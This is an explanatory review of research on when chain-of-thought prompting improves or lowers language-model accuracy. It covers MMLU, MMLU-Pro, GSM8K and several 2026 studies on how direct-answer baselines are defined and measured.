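Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B shows both effects more strongly. On the recall subjects, one chain of thought lowered its score from 80.7% to 79.3%, and a vote over 20 chains raised it to 81.7%. The loss resembles those of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MMLU, and some of it evidently came from answers that varied from chain to chain, which a vote can correct.

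The split between symbolic and recall subjects is coarse. GPT-4o gained only 2 points on business ethics, which counts as symbolic, but 14.3 on moral scenarios, which counts as recall. The largest gain was 40.4 points, on high school mathematics. Voting over five chains takes about five times as much output as using one, and it added only 0.7 points on recall subjects. The 88.9% is the highest MMLU score that Hoshino and colleagues know of for GPT-4o, but it is only 0.2 points above the chain-of-thought score in Wang and colleagues' table.

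The two teams' scores differ far more for direct answers. Wang and colleagues measured 87.2% for GPT-4o and Hoshino and colleagues 83.3%, so the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU is 1.5 points in one paper and 4.6 in the other. Hoshino and colleagues used a later version of the model, gave no examples and capped direct replies at 20 tokens, and any of these could have lowered the score. If the earlier calculation starts from 4.6 points, the predicted gain on the MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro is nearly 10 points instead of 3, so the new questions would account for less of the overall gain.

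### MMLU-Pro in 2026

GPT-4o led MMLU-Pro in mid-2024 with 72.6%. In late November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 89.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 89.5%. Both are reasoning models, and their developers have since released newer ones. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index, which probably explains why the leaderboard doesn't include the newer models. The best scores are now within a point of each other, which is the problem MMLU-Pro was built to solve.

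Smaller models still score much higher with reasoning on. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested models on 200 MMLU-Pro questions with the reasoning mode off and then on. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 38.0% to 71.5%, Qwen3.8-27B from 56.5% to 83.0% and DeepSeek V4-Flash from 62.5% to 82.5%. Reasoning took 16 to 26 times as long. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol scored 83.5% and GPT-6-Luna 84.5%, which matches Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash with reasoning on, within a margin of error of about 5 points. However, some of the GPT-6 replies may contain written steps, as with Qwen4-Max on GSM8K.

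*Think Twice* (2026) repeats Wang and colleagues' comparison on two small Metis-1.6 models, using a single set of evaluation software. The stronger model, Logos, gained 6.4 points from reasoning on MMLU and 15.1 on MMLU-Pro. The weaker one, Praxis, gained 3.0 on MMLU and 2.3 on MMLU-Pro. Harder questions increased the gain only for the model that could solve more of them by reasoning. Similarly, the smallest models of 2022 gained nothing from chain of thought on GSM8K.

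## The 2024 review of 110 papers and 20 datasets

GSM8K and MMLU suggest that chain-of-thought prompting brings large gains on calculation and small ones on recall, but two benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues checked it more widely by collecting comparisons that other researchers had published and running their own on 20 datasets.

### The published comparisons

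The team started from the 4,642 papers of three 2024 conferences: ICLR (machine learning), EACL and NAACL (both language processing). A text search left 516 papers that mention chain of thought at least twice. They read these and kept the 110 that test both chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts on the same model and dataset, with scores from 0 to 100. They excluded models that take images, models fine-tuned to write chains of thought, and methods that use outside tools or several calls per question, such as self-consistency. The 110 papers contain 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

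Where a paper tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best-scoring direct prompt and the best-scoring chain-of-thought prompt. This probably favours chain of thought a little, because researchers who propose a new reasoning prompt usually try more versions of it than of the direct prompt. The best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than a single one.

The team sorted the tasks into 14 categories. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, which a program could solve, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph. It added 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, accuracy averaged 45.5% with direct answers and 56.9% with chain of thought. In the other categories, it averaged 56.1% and 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count that 0.7-point difference in favour of chain of thought, because chain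 of thought uses much more computation.

The review also examines the ten papers with the largest gains outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. Several of these still involve symbolic steps. The largest gain is on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of difficult tasks, including a navigation task that looks spatial but mostly requires counting steps. Each question in MMLU's moral scenarios requires two separate judgements, which the answer options combine. This may explain GPT-4o's large gain on that subject in Hoshino and colleagues' test. A few outliers remain unexplained, including a private dataset for rating dialogues.

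### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent, when the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Category | Includes | Direct answer | Chain of thought | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
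| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, ARC | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Law school admission test, murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | Everyday physical and social questions | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

Sprague and colleagues report the largest gains as 41.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 66.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Their full results include slightly larger gains of 45.3 points for GPT-4o Mini on MATH and 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K.

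The average gain for mathematics would be larger without GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Sprague and colleagues counted as mathematics. The mean gain on the other three mathematical datasets is about 37 points. On GPQA, all 14 models scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt, which is about what guessing among four options gives, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 2 7B. A fault in the run, such as a mismatch between the options and the answer key, would explain this better than equal ability.

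Most of the non-mathematical datasets are multiple choice, so the answer format could be hiding a benefit of chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues tested this on two datasets without options. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, chain-of-thought gave no overall improvement. On BiGGen Bench, the models planned a long reply before writing it, which slightly improved the grades a second model gave to the reply alone.

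Worked examples substantially changed the effect of chain of thought on only one dataset, the team allocation questions of MuSR, in which the model must assign people to tasks. Without examples, chain of thought lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 66.8% to 65.2%. With one example, it raised the score from 63.6% to 89.2%. Sprague and colleagues think the last step of these problems is hard to describe in an instruction and easier to show with an example.

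They then used a paired bootstrap to check whether the small gains on the 13 knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense datasets could be due to chance. This method draws questions at random with replacement, keeps the model's two answers to each question together, and recomputes the gain. Repeating this many times shows how often the gain would vanish with a different sample of questions. Because 14 models and 13 datasets give 182 comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance, the team divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 182 and required a p-value below 0.00027.

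Chain of thought gave a significant gain in 59 of the 182 comparisons. MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for 26 of these, StrategyQA for 10, and MuSR for 6. StrategyQA and MuSR were both designed to require several steps. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated facts ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?"). The threshold is strict enough to miss a real gain of a point or two, so chain of thought may also have helped in some of the other 123 comparisons.

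### The equals-sign test

MMLU and MMLU-Pro mix calculation with recall, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would identify the questions where chain of thought helps. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and the models' outputs, and the equals sign stood out. A rule using only that feature worked as well as the full classifier. The rule groups questions by whether the question or the model's chain of thought contains "=".

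For Llama 3.1 70B, 10.6% of MMLU questions fall in the first group, and they account for 94% of the gain. Sprague and colleagues report a share of up to 95%, which is close to the top of a wide range. The median share across the 14 models is about 62%, and the share for Llama 2 7B is under 10%. On MMLU-Pro, where about two fifths of the questions are in the first group, the median is about 89%.

The same results help explain why chain of thought raises scores so much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The table gives GPT-4o's figures. Dividing each group's contribution by its share of the questions gives the gain within the group.

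| GPT-4o | Share of questions with "=" | Gain on those questions | Gain on the rest | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10.3% | 23 points | 2 points | 4.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 39 points | 1 point | 17.7 points |

If MMLU had the same share of equals-sign questions as MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o's gain on each group stayed the same, GPT-4o's overall gain on MMLU would be 0.441 × 23 + 0.559 × 2, or about 11 points. The larger share of equals-sign questions in MMLU-Pro accounts for roughly half of the difference between the benchmarks. The other half comes from larger gains on those questions, which is consistent with MMLU-Pro's harder questions and more plausible wrong options.

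The rule depends on the chain of thought, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide in advance which questions need reasoning. For example, with a question about interest rates, an equals sign may appear only once the model starts working on it.

### Separating the plan from its execution

A model that answers a word problem directly, without chain of thought, could fail because it does not work out which operations to perform or because it cannot carry them out without writing down the intermediate results. To separate these causes, Sprague and colleagues had the model write a plan as a program. For the library problem, the plan would be a few lines of Python that set the shelves to 18, the books per shelf to 24 and the loans to 150, then define the remainder as shelves times books minus loans. This plan contains every operation but not the intermediate result, 432, or the answer, 282.

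They compared five ways of reaching the answer, all with worked examples in the prompt:

1. The model answers directly.
2. The model writes an ordinary chain of thought.
3. The model writes the plan, then states the answer at once.
4. The model writes the plan, then works through it step by step.
5. The model writes the plan and a program executes it.

For mathematics, the program in the fifth setting is the Python interpreter. For logic, the plan is a set of formal statements, which the automatic theorem prover Z3 solves. The mathematics datasets are GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers. The logic datasets are ContextHub and FOLIO, where the model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or undetermined. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B in percent, using only the easier deductive questions from ContextHub.

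| Setting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Plan, then Python or Z3 | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, the plan alone adds 3 points to the direct score, while chain of thought adds 57. Running the plans in Python gives the right answer 94.4% of the time. The model can therefore write a correct program and still be unable to give its result without first writing down the intermediate values, as it does in a chain of thought.

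In 2022, Wei and colleagues attributed the failure of equation-only prompts on GSM8K to the difficulty of translating a problem's wording into an equation. Llama 3.1 70B has little trouble with that translation, but the plan still does not help it much.

On GSM8K-Hard, the model makes arithmetic errors even when it writes out the steps, and Python beats chain of thought by 20 points. But a program that is right for small numbers should also be right for large ones, so arithmetic errors can't explain Python's fall from 94.4% to 68.0%. The larger numbers substituted into the problems may have made some of them nonsensical or their stored answers wrong.

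Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a symbolic solver. FOLIO is the exception in their table, because Z3 could not run 17% of the model's formal statements and the evaluators replaced those answers with random guesses, which removed the solver's advantage. Chain of thought adds only 3 points on FOLIO. It can still be used on questions about law or everyday life, for which no solver exists.

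### What could distort the gains

Sprague and colleagues gave chain-of-thought prompting more computation than direct prompting. On GSM8K, a typical direct answer begins about 28 characters into the reply, and a chain-of-thought answer begins after 440 to 1,050 characters. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of computation to run several direct prompts and combine their answers. This would hardly change the result for mathematics, where the gains are large, but it could erase an average gain of 0.7 points.

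Some models may also have seen the benchmarks in training. A model can give memorised answers without reasoning, so contamination would raise direct-answer scores and make the gains from chain-of-thought look too small. Sprague and colleagues argue that contamination did not affect their conclusions, because they included recent datasets and small models, which have less capacity to memorise. The very low direct-answer scores on GSM8K-Hard also make widespread memorisation of that set unlikely.

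The team asked for direct answers with prompts such as "immediately generate the answer", which a model may ignore, so they recorded where in each output the answer began. They report that direct answers start within the first 60 characters on average. The one exception in their zero-shot results is Gemini 1.5 Pro on FOLIO, at 70 characters. On GSM8K, nearly every model starts its answer so early that there is little room for reasoning before it. Most evaluators check this less carefully, but the result applies to the models of 2024. Ariel and colleagues found that many models of 2026 reason in writing despite such a request.

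The 20 datasets are also all in English and include almost no long-horizon planning, where researchers still disagree about whether chain of thought helps.

### Tasks on which chain of thought lowers accuracy

An average gain near zero can hide losses on particular kinds of question. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such losses using psychology research on tasks that people do worse when they deliberate or put their reasoning into words. They expected chain of thought to hurt a model on such a task only if the reason people do worse also applies to the model. They chose six tasks, three where they thought the reason applies and three where they thought it does not.

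In the first task, the model sees strings of letters built from hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow the same rules. GPT-4o got 94.0% right when it answered directly and 62.5% with chain of thought. Tree of thought, which explores several lines of reasoning per question, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. The largest loss Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o, so other differences between the two models may contribute to it.

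The second task is to recognise a face among several photographs, where words describe only crudely what the model sees. All six models tested lost accuracy with chain of thought, five of them by a significant margin. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%.

In the third task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the class correctly 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has a unique colour, so the model could look up the earlier feedback for that colour. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to label every vehicle correctly when answering directly, and 12.5 with chain of thought. With chain of thought, it stalled at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions.

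The other tasks gave mixed results, as Liu and colleagues had predicted. When the model had to spot logical contradictions, chain of thought raised GPT-4o from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference on a spatial puzzle about tilting cups. When the model chose the best of four apartments from long descriptions, chain of thought mostly helped, though Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the closest choices, largely because it often gave no answer after its reasoning.

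These experiments show that large losses can occur. They are weak evidence of how common such losses are, because Liu and colleagues picked the tasks to find them, and most benchmarks contain nothing similar.

Some reported losses from chain of thought come from how answers are scored. Vats, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on 28,000 generated mathematics problems in 56 subtopics. Chain of thought raised overall accuracy from 28.8% to 39.0% but lowered it by 32.5 points on comparison tasks, such as sorting numbers. They suggest that sorting needs "holistic processing" and that written steps interfere with it.

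A fault in reading or matching the answers is more likely. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 0% on all four true-or-false subtopics, a total of 2,000 questions. Random guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-4o also scored 0% on the harder sorting problems, yet in a separate experiment by the same team, allowing reasoning raised accuracy on that subtopic from 28% to 76%.

### Retests with newer models

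Reasoning modes produce much longer chains of thought than the 2024 prompts did, and researchers have since compared these modes on and off, or at low and high settings. The ranking of tasks by gain has mostly held. Ariel and colleagues measured a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, much like MuSiQue's.

*GIM* (2026) compares low and high thinking settings across many kinds of question, measuring gains on a scale of estimated ability instead of in percentage points. More thinking added 0.67 to 0.72 on puzzles, planning, and spatial and lateral thinking, and 0.33 to 0.37 on geography, biology and web search. No category got worse. Knowledge questions gained about half as much as reasoning questions, which is more than the 2024 results would suggest. However, both settings include some reasoning, and the extra thinking may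 also help with the harder parts of a search.

Models trained to reason at length may benefit on verbal logic, where a chain-of-thought prompt alone did not help earlier models. In Sprague and colleagues' runs, the 14 models of 2024 gained nothing on average from chain of thought on the logical reasoning or reading comprehension questions of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested later models on 1,037 questions. Reasoning mode added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, though both were already close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension.

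The size of the gain can also depend heavily on the model. In *WearableQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about health data from wearable devices, chain of thought improved Claude Opus 4.6 by up to 27 points on questions about a single signal, while open-weight models gained 2.3 points on average. Part of any gain may come from reducing a model's bias toward one answer letter. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, picked the same letter 51% of the time when answering directly, but its choices were spread almost evenly with chain of thought.

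Losses have not disappeared either:

- *Perception.* *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports marginal or negative effects of chain of thought when models have to perceive something in an image, in line with the face recognition results.
- *Operations on characters.* In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did worse with its reasoning mode on, especially at recognising palindromes, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. These tasks are symbolic, but the models already solve nearly all of them directly.
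- *Trick questions.* *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with social intent and hurt on some questions about physics and wording, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and it then reasoned its way to a wrong one.
- *Other people's beliefs.* In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning went with more failures. Difficult questions could cause both, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the length itself seems to do some of the harm.

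### Using chain of thought selectively

Sprague and colleagues recommend using chain of thought only where it helps, which keeps most of the accuracy and cuts most of the output. By their equals-sign figures, if GPT-4o used chain of thought only on the questions in the first group, it would keep 17.1 of its 17.7 points of gain on MMLU-Pro, but only 2.4 of 4.2 on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B would keep 1.8 of 1.9 points on MMLU.

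An evaluator has to choose a protocol by subject or by dataset, before seeing any chain of thought, and will use the wrong one for some questions. For example, an evaluator might treat business as a recall subject, although its questions often involve sums and it was among the three MMLU-Pro subjects where chain of thought most reduced the errors of both Llama 3.1 models. An evaluator can run both protocols on a small sample of each subject and use chain of thought where the gain is clear. The sample should be separate from the questions that count towards the score. Otherwise the evaluator picks whichever protocol did better by chance on the test, as with the best-of-several prompts in the published papers.

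Every model in a ranking also has to use chain-of-thought on the same questions. If one model reasons on all of MMLU and another only on its math questions, a two-point difference may come from the protocol. If a model's reasoning mode can't be switched off, selective use can only mean a lower thinking setting on some questions, which saves fewer tokens than answering directly would.

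## What counts as a direct answer: two studies from 2026

The CoT gain is the chain-of-thought score minus the direct-answer score. If a model told to answer at once writes out its reasoning anyway, its direct score already includes part of the benefit, and the measured gain is too small. A drug trial has the same problem when some of the control patients take the drug.

Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons between a prompting method and a direct answer. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its direct answers. The other four seem to be the ones that scored answer options by probability or ended the prompt with an answer cue, as Kojima and colleagues did in 2022. About half of the 20 comparisons test chain of thought or a reasoning mode, and the rest test methods such as giving the model a persona.

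The 16 papers are not equally exposed to this problem. One of them, Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper, used a direct prompt with eight answer-only examples, which discourage written reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues placed five answer-only examples before each GSM8K question, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. They used much newer models, but the drop suggests that Wei and colleagues' baseline was close to a true direct answer. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting are more doubtful when the direct prompt simply asks a recent model for its final answer.

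### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues asked each model every question in three ways, always requesting the answer in a typeset box. In the CoT run, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working, and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens. For a forced answer, the researchers used the same request but started the model's reply with the opening of the box, and the model had at most 16 tokens to fill it.

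One of their questions asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When asked for the answer alone, one Qwen3 model first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. That reply took 84 tokens, compared with 218 for its chain of thought. When the researchers started the answer box for it, the model wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the question asks only for the multiplier, 3/2.

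The main panel has 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The experiment was repeated on six more open-weight models, four of them with 70 billion parameters or more. It was also repeated on Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, mostly with 100 questions per benchmark.

The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a subset of the MATH competition problems), BIG-Bench Hard and HotpotQA. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a score, so the researchers averaged each model's gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. They ran HotpotQA only after finishing their analysis of the other three, to test whether the findings held on a new benchmark. HotpotQA answers are often long names, so they allowed 64 tokens for its forced answers.

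### How often models reason anyway

A requested answer counts as long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and w is the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Across the panel, w averaged 43% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

Some long replies contain no reasoning and only restate the question. Ariel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read about 2,500 requested answers and check each for a step, such as a calculation, that the question did not already state. It found one in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in no more than 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper limit on how often models reasoned, and they probably did so in about a quarter of their requested answers on GSM8K.

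This was enough to change the scores. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long replies, chains of thought scored 46.9%, requested answers 38.0% and forced answers 17.7%. On the questions that drew short replies, requested answers scored 24.3% and forced answers 27.9%.

The effect was large even for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model on both mathematics benchmarks. Across the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, it gave long replies to 79% of requests for the answer alone. Chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points over its score when asked for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over its score when forced to answer directly. The 2.7-point gain understates how much the model needs written reasoning on competition problems, because it usually writes out its reasoning under either prompt.

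The same thing happened on GSM8K, on a smaller scale. Qwen4-Max's gain of 1.4 points there becomes 6.1 points against forced answers.

### Which models gain most

Models differ widely in how often they reason when asked not to (w), so their gains shrink by different proportions and the order of the models changes. The table shows GSM8K results for four of the additional models, in percent and points. The scoring is lenient and also accepts a correct answer outside the box.

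| Model | w | Requested answer | Forced answer | Chain of thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | +38.8 | +60.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3% | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | +40.4 | +40.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10% | 71.2 | 69.2 | 97.0 | +25.8 | +27.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.3% | 40.2 | 51.2 | 97.0 | +56.8 | +45.8 |

Llama 3.1 70B scored 56.4% when asked for the answer alone, but it wrote out many of its solutions anyway. Without written solutions, it solved about a third of the problems, and from that baseline it gained 20 points more from chain of thought than Mistral Large 3 did. If the 56.4% is used as the baseline instead, the two models look almost identical before chain of thought, and Mistral Large 3 appears to gain slightly more from it.

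Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models in the panel to see which gained more from chain-of-thought prompting. Switching the baseline from requested to forced direct answers reversed the order of 20% of the pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the prompt template reversed between 4% and 8%. Many of the reversed pairs had similar gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines also changed order.

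These reversals affect the question of whether strong or weak models benefit more. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that chain of thought helps large models, while Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that it mainly helps models that reason only when prompted, which are often older or smaller. The 2025 result is based on requested answers.

In the panel, a model that was 10 points more accurate than another on MATH-500 when answering directly gained about 11 points more from chain of thought when compared with forced direct answers, but only 0.3 points more when compared with requested ones. On GSM8K, stronger models gained more over forced answers and less over requested ones. So part of the apparent decline in the value of chain of thought for strong models comes from their using it without being prompted to.

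The choice of baseline has less effect on which kinds of task gain more from chain-of-thought prompting. In BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained more than language tasks under both baselines, as expected from the 2024 review.

### The effect of one sentence

To test whether written reasoning causes the difference, Ariel and colleagues changed only the sentence that asks for the final answer, trying four wordings on GSM8K and MATH-500. Some wordings produced long replies much more often than others, and scores for requested answers varied with the frequency of long replies. On GSM8K, the panel's requested answers scored 6.8 points higher than its forced answers under one wording and 17.8 points higher under another.

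Requested accuracy rose with w in every model whose w changed by at least 0.2 across the wordings (13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500), while forced accuracy stayed flat. On GSM8K, rewording the sentence reversed the order of gains in 13% of pairs with requested answers and 1% with forced answers.

Two more extreme requests had the expected effect. When the prompt gave no instruction about showing working, every model replied at length on GSM8K, and switching the baseline reversed almost half of the pairs. When the prompt forbade it "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were still long. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six requests.

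A requested baseline is therefore hard to reproduce unless the evaluator publishes the exact wording of the request. Two evaluators could ask for "the answer only" in slightly different words and measure gains 10 points apart on the same models.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

An evaluator who knows w can estimate how much of the gain the requested baseline hides. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers and R its accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought and its short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

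R = w·C + (1 − w)·F

and the gain over requested answers is

C − R = C − w·C − (1 − w)·F = (1 − w)(C − F)

The gain from chain-of-thought over requested direct answers is therefore only 1 − w times the gain over forced answers. The two gains are equal if the model never reasons when asked not to, and the gain over requested answers falls to zero if it always does. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

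Neither assumption is exactly true. On MATH-500, long replies to direct-answer prompts were 9 points less accurate than chains of thought for the same questions, probably because some of the long replies contained no reasoning. Models also tended to reply at length to harder questions, so the questions with long replies differ in difficulty from those with short ones. A more careful version of the formula, which computes the gain only from questions with short replies, led to similar choices between models.

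Still, the simple version works fairly well on mathematics. Ariel and colleagues used the forced gains to predict the order of the requested gains on MATH-500 and got 84 of 406 pairs wrong. Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w reduced the errors to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced them from 83 to 48. Fifty questions per model were enough to estimate w on both benchmarks, and the answers don't need grading because only their length counts.

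The formula underestimates the gain for Qwen3.5-122B, the last model in the table. The model's w is almost zero, so the formula predicts a gain of 45.7 points over requested answers, but the measured gain was 56.8 points. The model's short requested answers were worse than its forced ones, which the second assumption rules out.

On HotpotQA, the correction did not help, partly because answer length does not indicate reasoning there. Only 20% of the requested answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, since a full name or title can take that many tokens. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens did not solve this, because most of the replies that contained reasoning were shorter than that.

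The other reason is that there was almost no gain to correct. On average, chain of thought scored 0.9 points above requested answers and 1.3 points below forced answers. Multiplying a negative gain by 1 − w can bring it closer to zero but can't make it positive. Something other than written reasoning separated the baselines on HotpotQA, such as how well each model kept to the answer format. Even so, switching baselines reversed the order of 21% of the model pairs, because tiny differences can reorder models whose gains are all close to zero.

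### Reasoning with the thinking mode off

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, used finer signs of reasoning than length. A month before Ariel and colleagues' study, they tested six models with a reasoning mode: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They separated each reply into the final answer and the visible text before it, and measured that text in three ways.

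The first measure is the share of replies that contain only the answer. The second is a relevance score, which uses embeddings from a separate model to compare the meaning of the text with that of the question. The third is the share of replies with at least one explicit step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judged whether there was such a step without seeing which model wrote the text, which prompt that model had received, or whether its answer was right. Restatements of the question and lead-ins like "The correct answer is" did not count as inference. On a sample of 600 replies, five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8% of the time.

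The third measure is closest to what an evaluator needs to know. The table gives the results with the reasoning mode off. The prompt for the first column asks only for the answer in a box, and the prompt for the second adds "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

| Type of question | Benchmarks | Replies with inference, mode off | Mode off and strict request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | BoolQ, StrategyQA | 5.2% | 0.1% |
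| Multiple choice | MMLU, MMLU-Pro | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | GSM8K, MATH | 99.7% | 62.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in 99.9% of its open-ended replies when its reasoning mode was off and it had no further instruction. Switching off a reasoning mode removes the separate block of reasoning but doesn't stop the model from showing its working in the ordinary reply. An evaluator who compares "thinking on" with "thinking off" on mathematics is usually comparing a long chain of thought with a shorter one.

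The strict request works much better on questions with few possible answers. To test whether answer format matters apart from subject, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that had numeric answers and rewrote them in two other formats. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 87% of its replies to the original questions, 37% when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself. Direct-answer scores on yes-or-no benchmarks are therefore more likely than those on GSM8K to come from replies without reasoning, even under the same instruction.

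### What the strict request costs

On the open-ended benchmarks, the strict request lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average for the five models whose reasoning mode can be switched off completely. This average excludes Gemini 3 Flash, whose reasoning can be reduced to a minimal setting but not switched off. The five models fall into two very different groups. The table shows how adding the strict request to the prompt affected each model.

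| Model | GSM8K replies with the answer alone | Change in GSM8K accuracy | MATH replies with the answer alone | Change in MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

The models that followed the instruction lost accuracy, and those that kept reasoning lost almost none, so the CoT gain measures how well a model follows the request. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 90.1% when told to think step by step and 90.0% under the strict request, a gain of 0.1 points. Qwen3-32B scored 94.2% and 44.4%, a gain of 49.8 points. Despite its smaller gain, Qwen3-4B needs written reasoning at least as much as Qwen3-32B. When Lei and colleagues opened the answer box for both models, accuracy on the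 two open-ended benchmarks combined fell to 18.6% for Qwen3-4B and 33.6% for Qwen3-32B.

### Choosing a baseline

Forced answers give steadier scores because the model has little room to reason and the wording of the request hardly matters. They are the better baseline for measuring how much written reasoning adds to what a model can do.

However, writing the start of a reply can change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B, a model in Ariel and colleagues' panel, scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Its requested answers were almost never long, so removing reasoning can't explain the gain. Leaving this model out lowered the share of reversed pairs by only about 2 to 3 points on the two mathematics benchmarks, so it does not explain the main finding.

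Lei and colleagues saw other side effects when they began replies with "The answer is" and an open box but let the models write up to 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left a third of the boxes empty, unclosed or without a readable answer. Some replies gave an answer, explained it and then corrected it. Others put the calculation inside the box, as in "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160". A 16-token limit prevents most of this, but a sum that short would nearly fit, so even a forced answer may contain a little working.

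Requested answers have the advantage of matching how people use models. A company that adds "answer only" to its prompts will get whatever the model does with that instruction, including any reasoning, so chain of thought's gain over requested answers is the right estimate of what the company would gain by switching.

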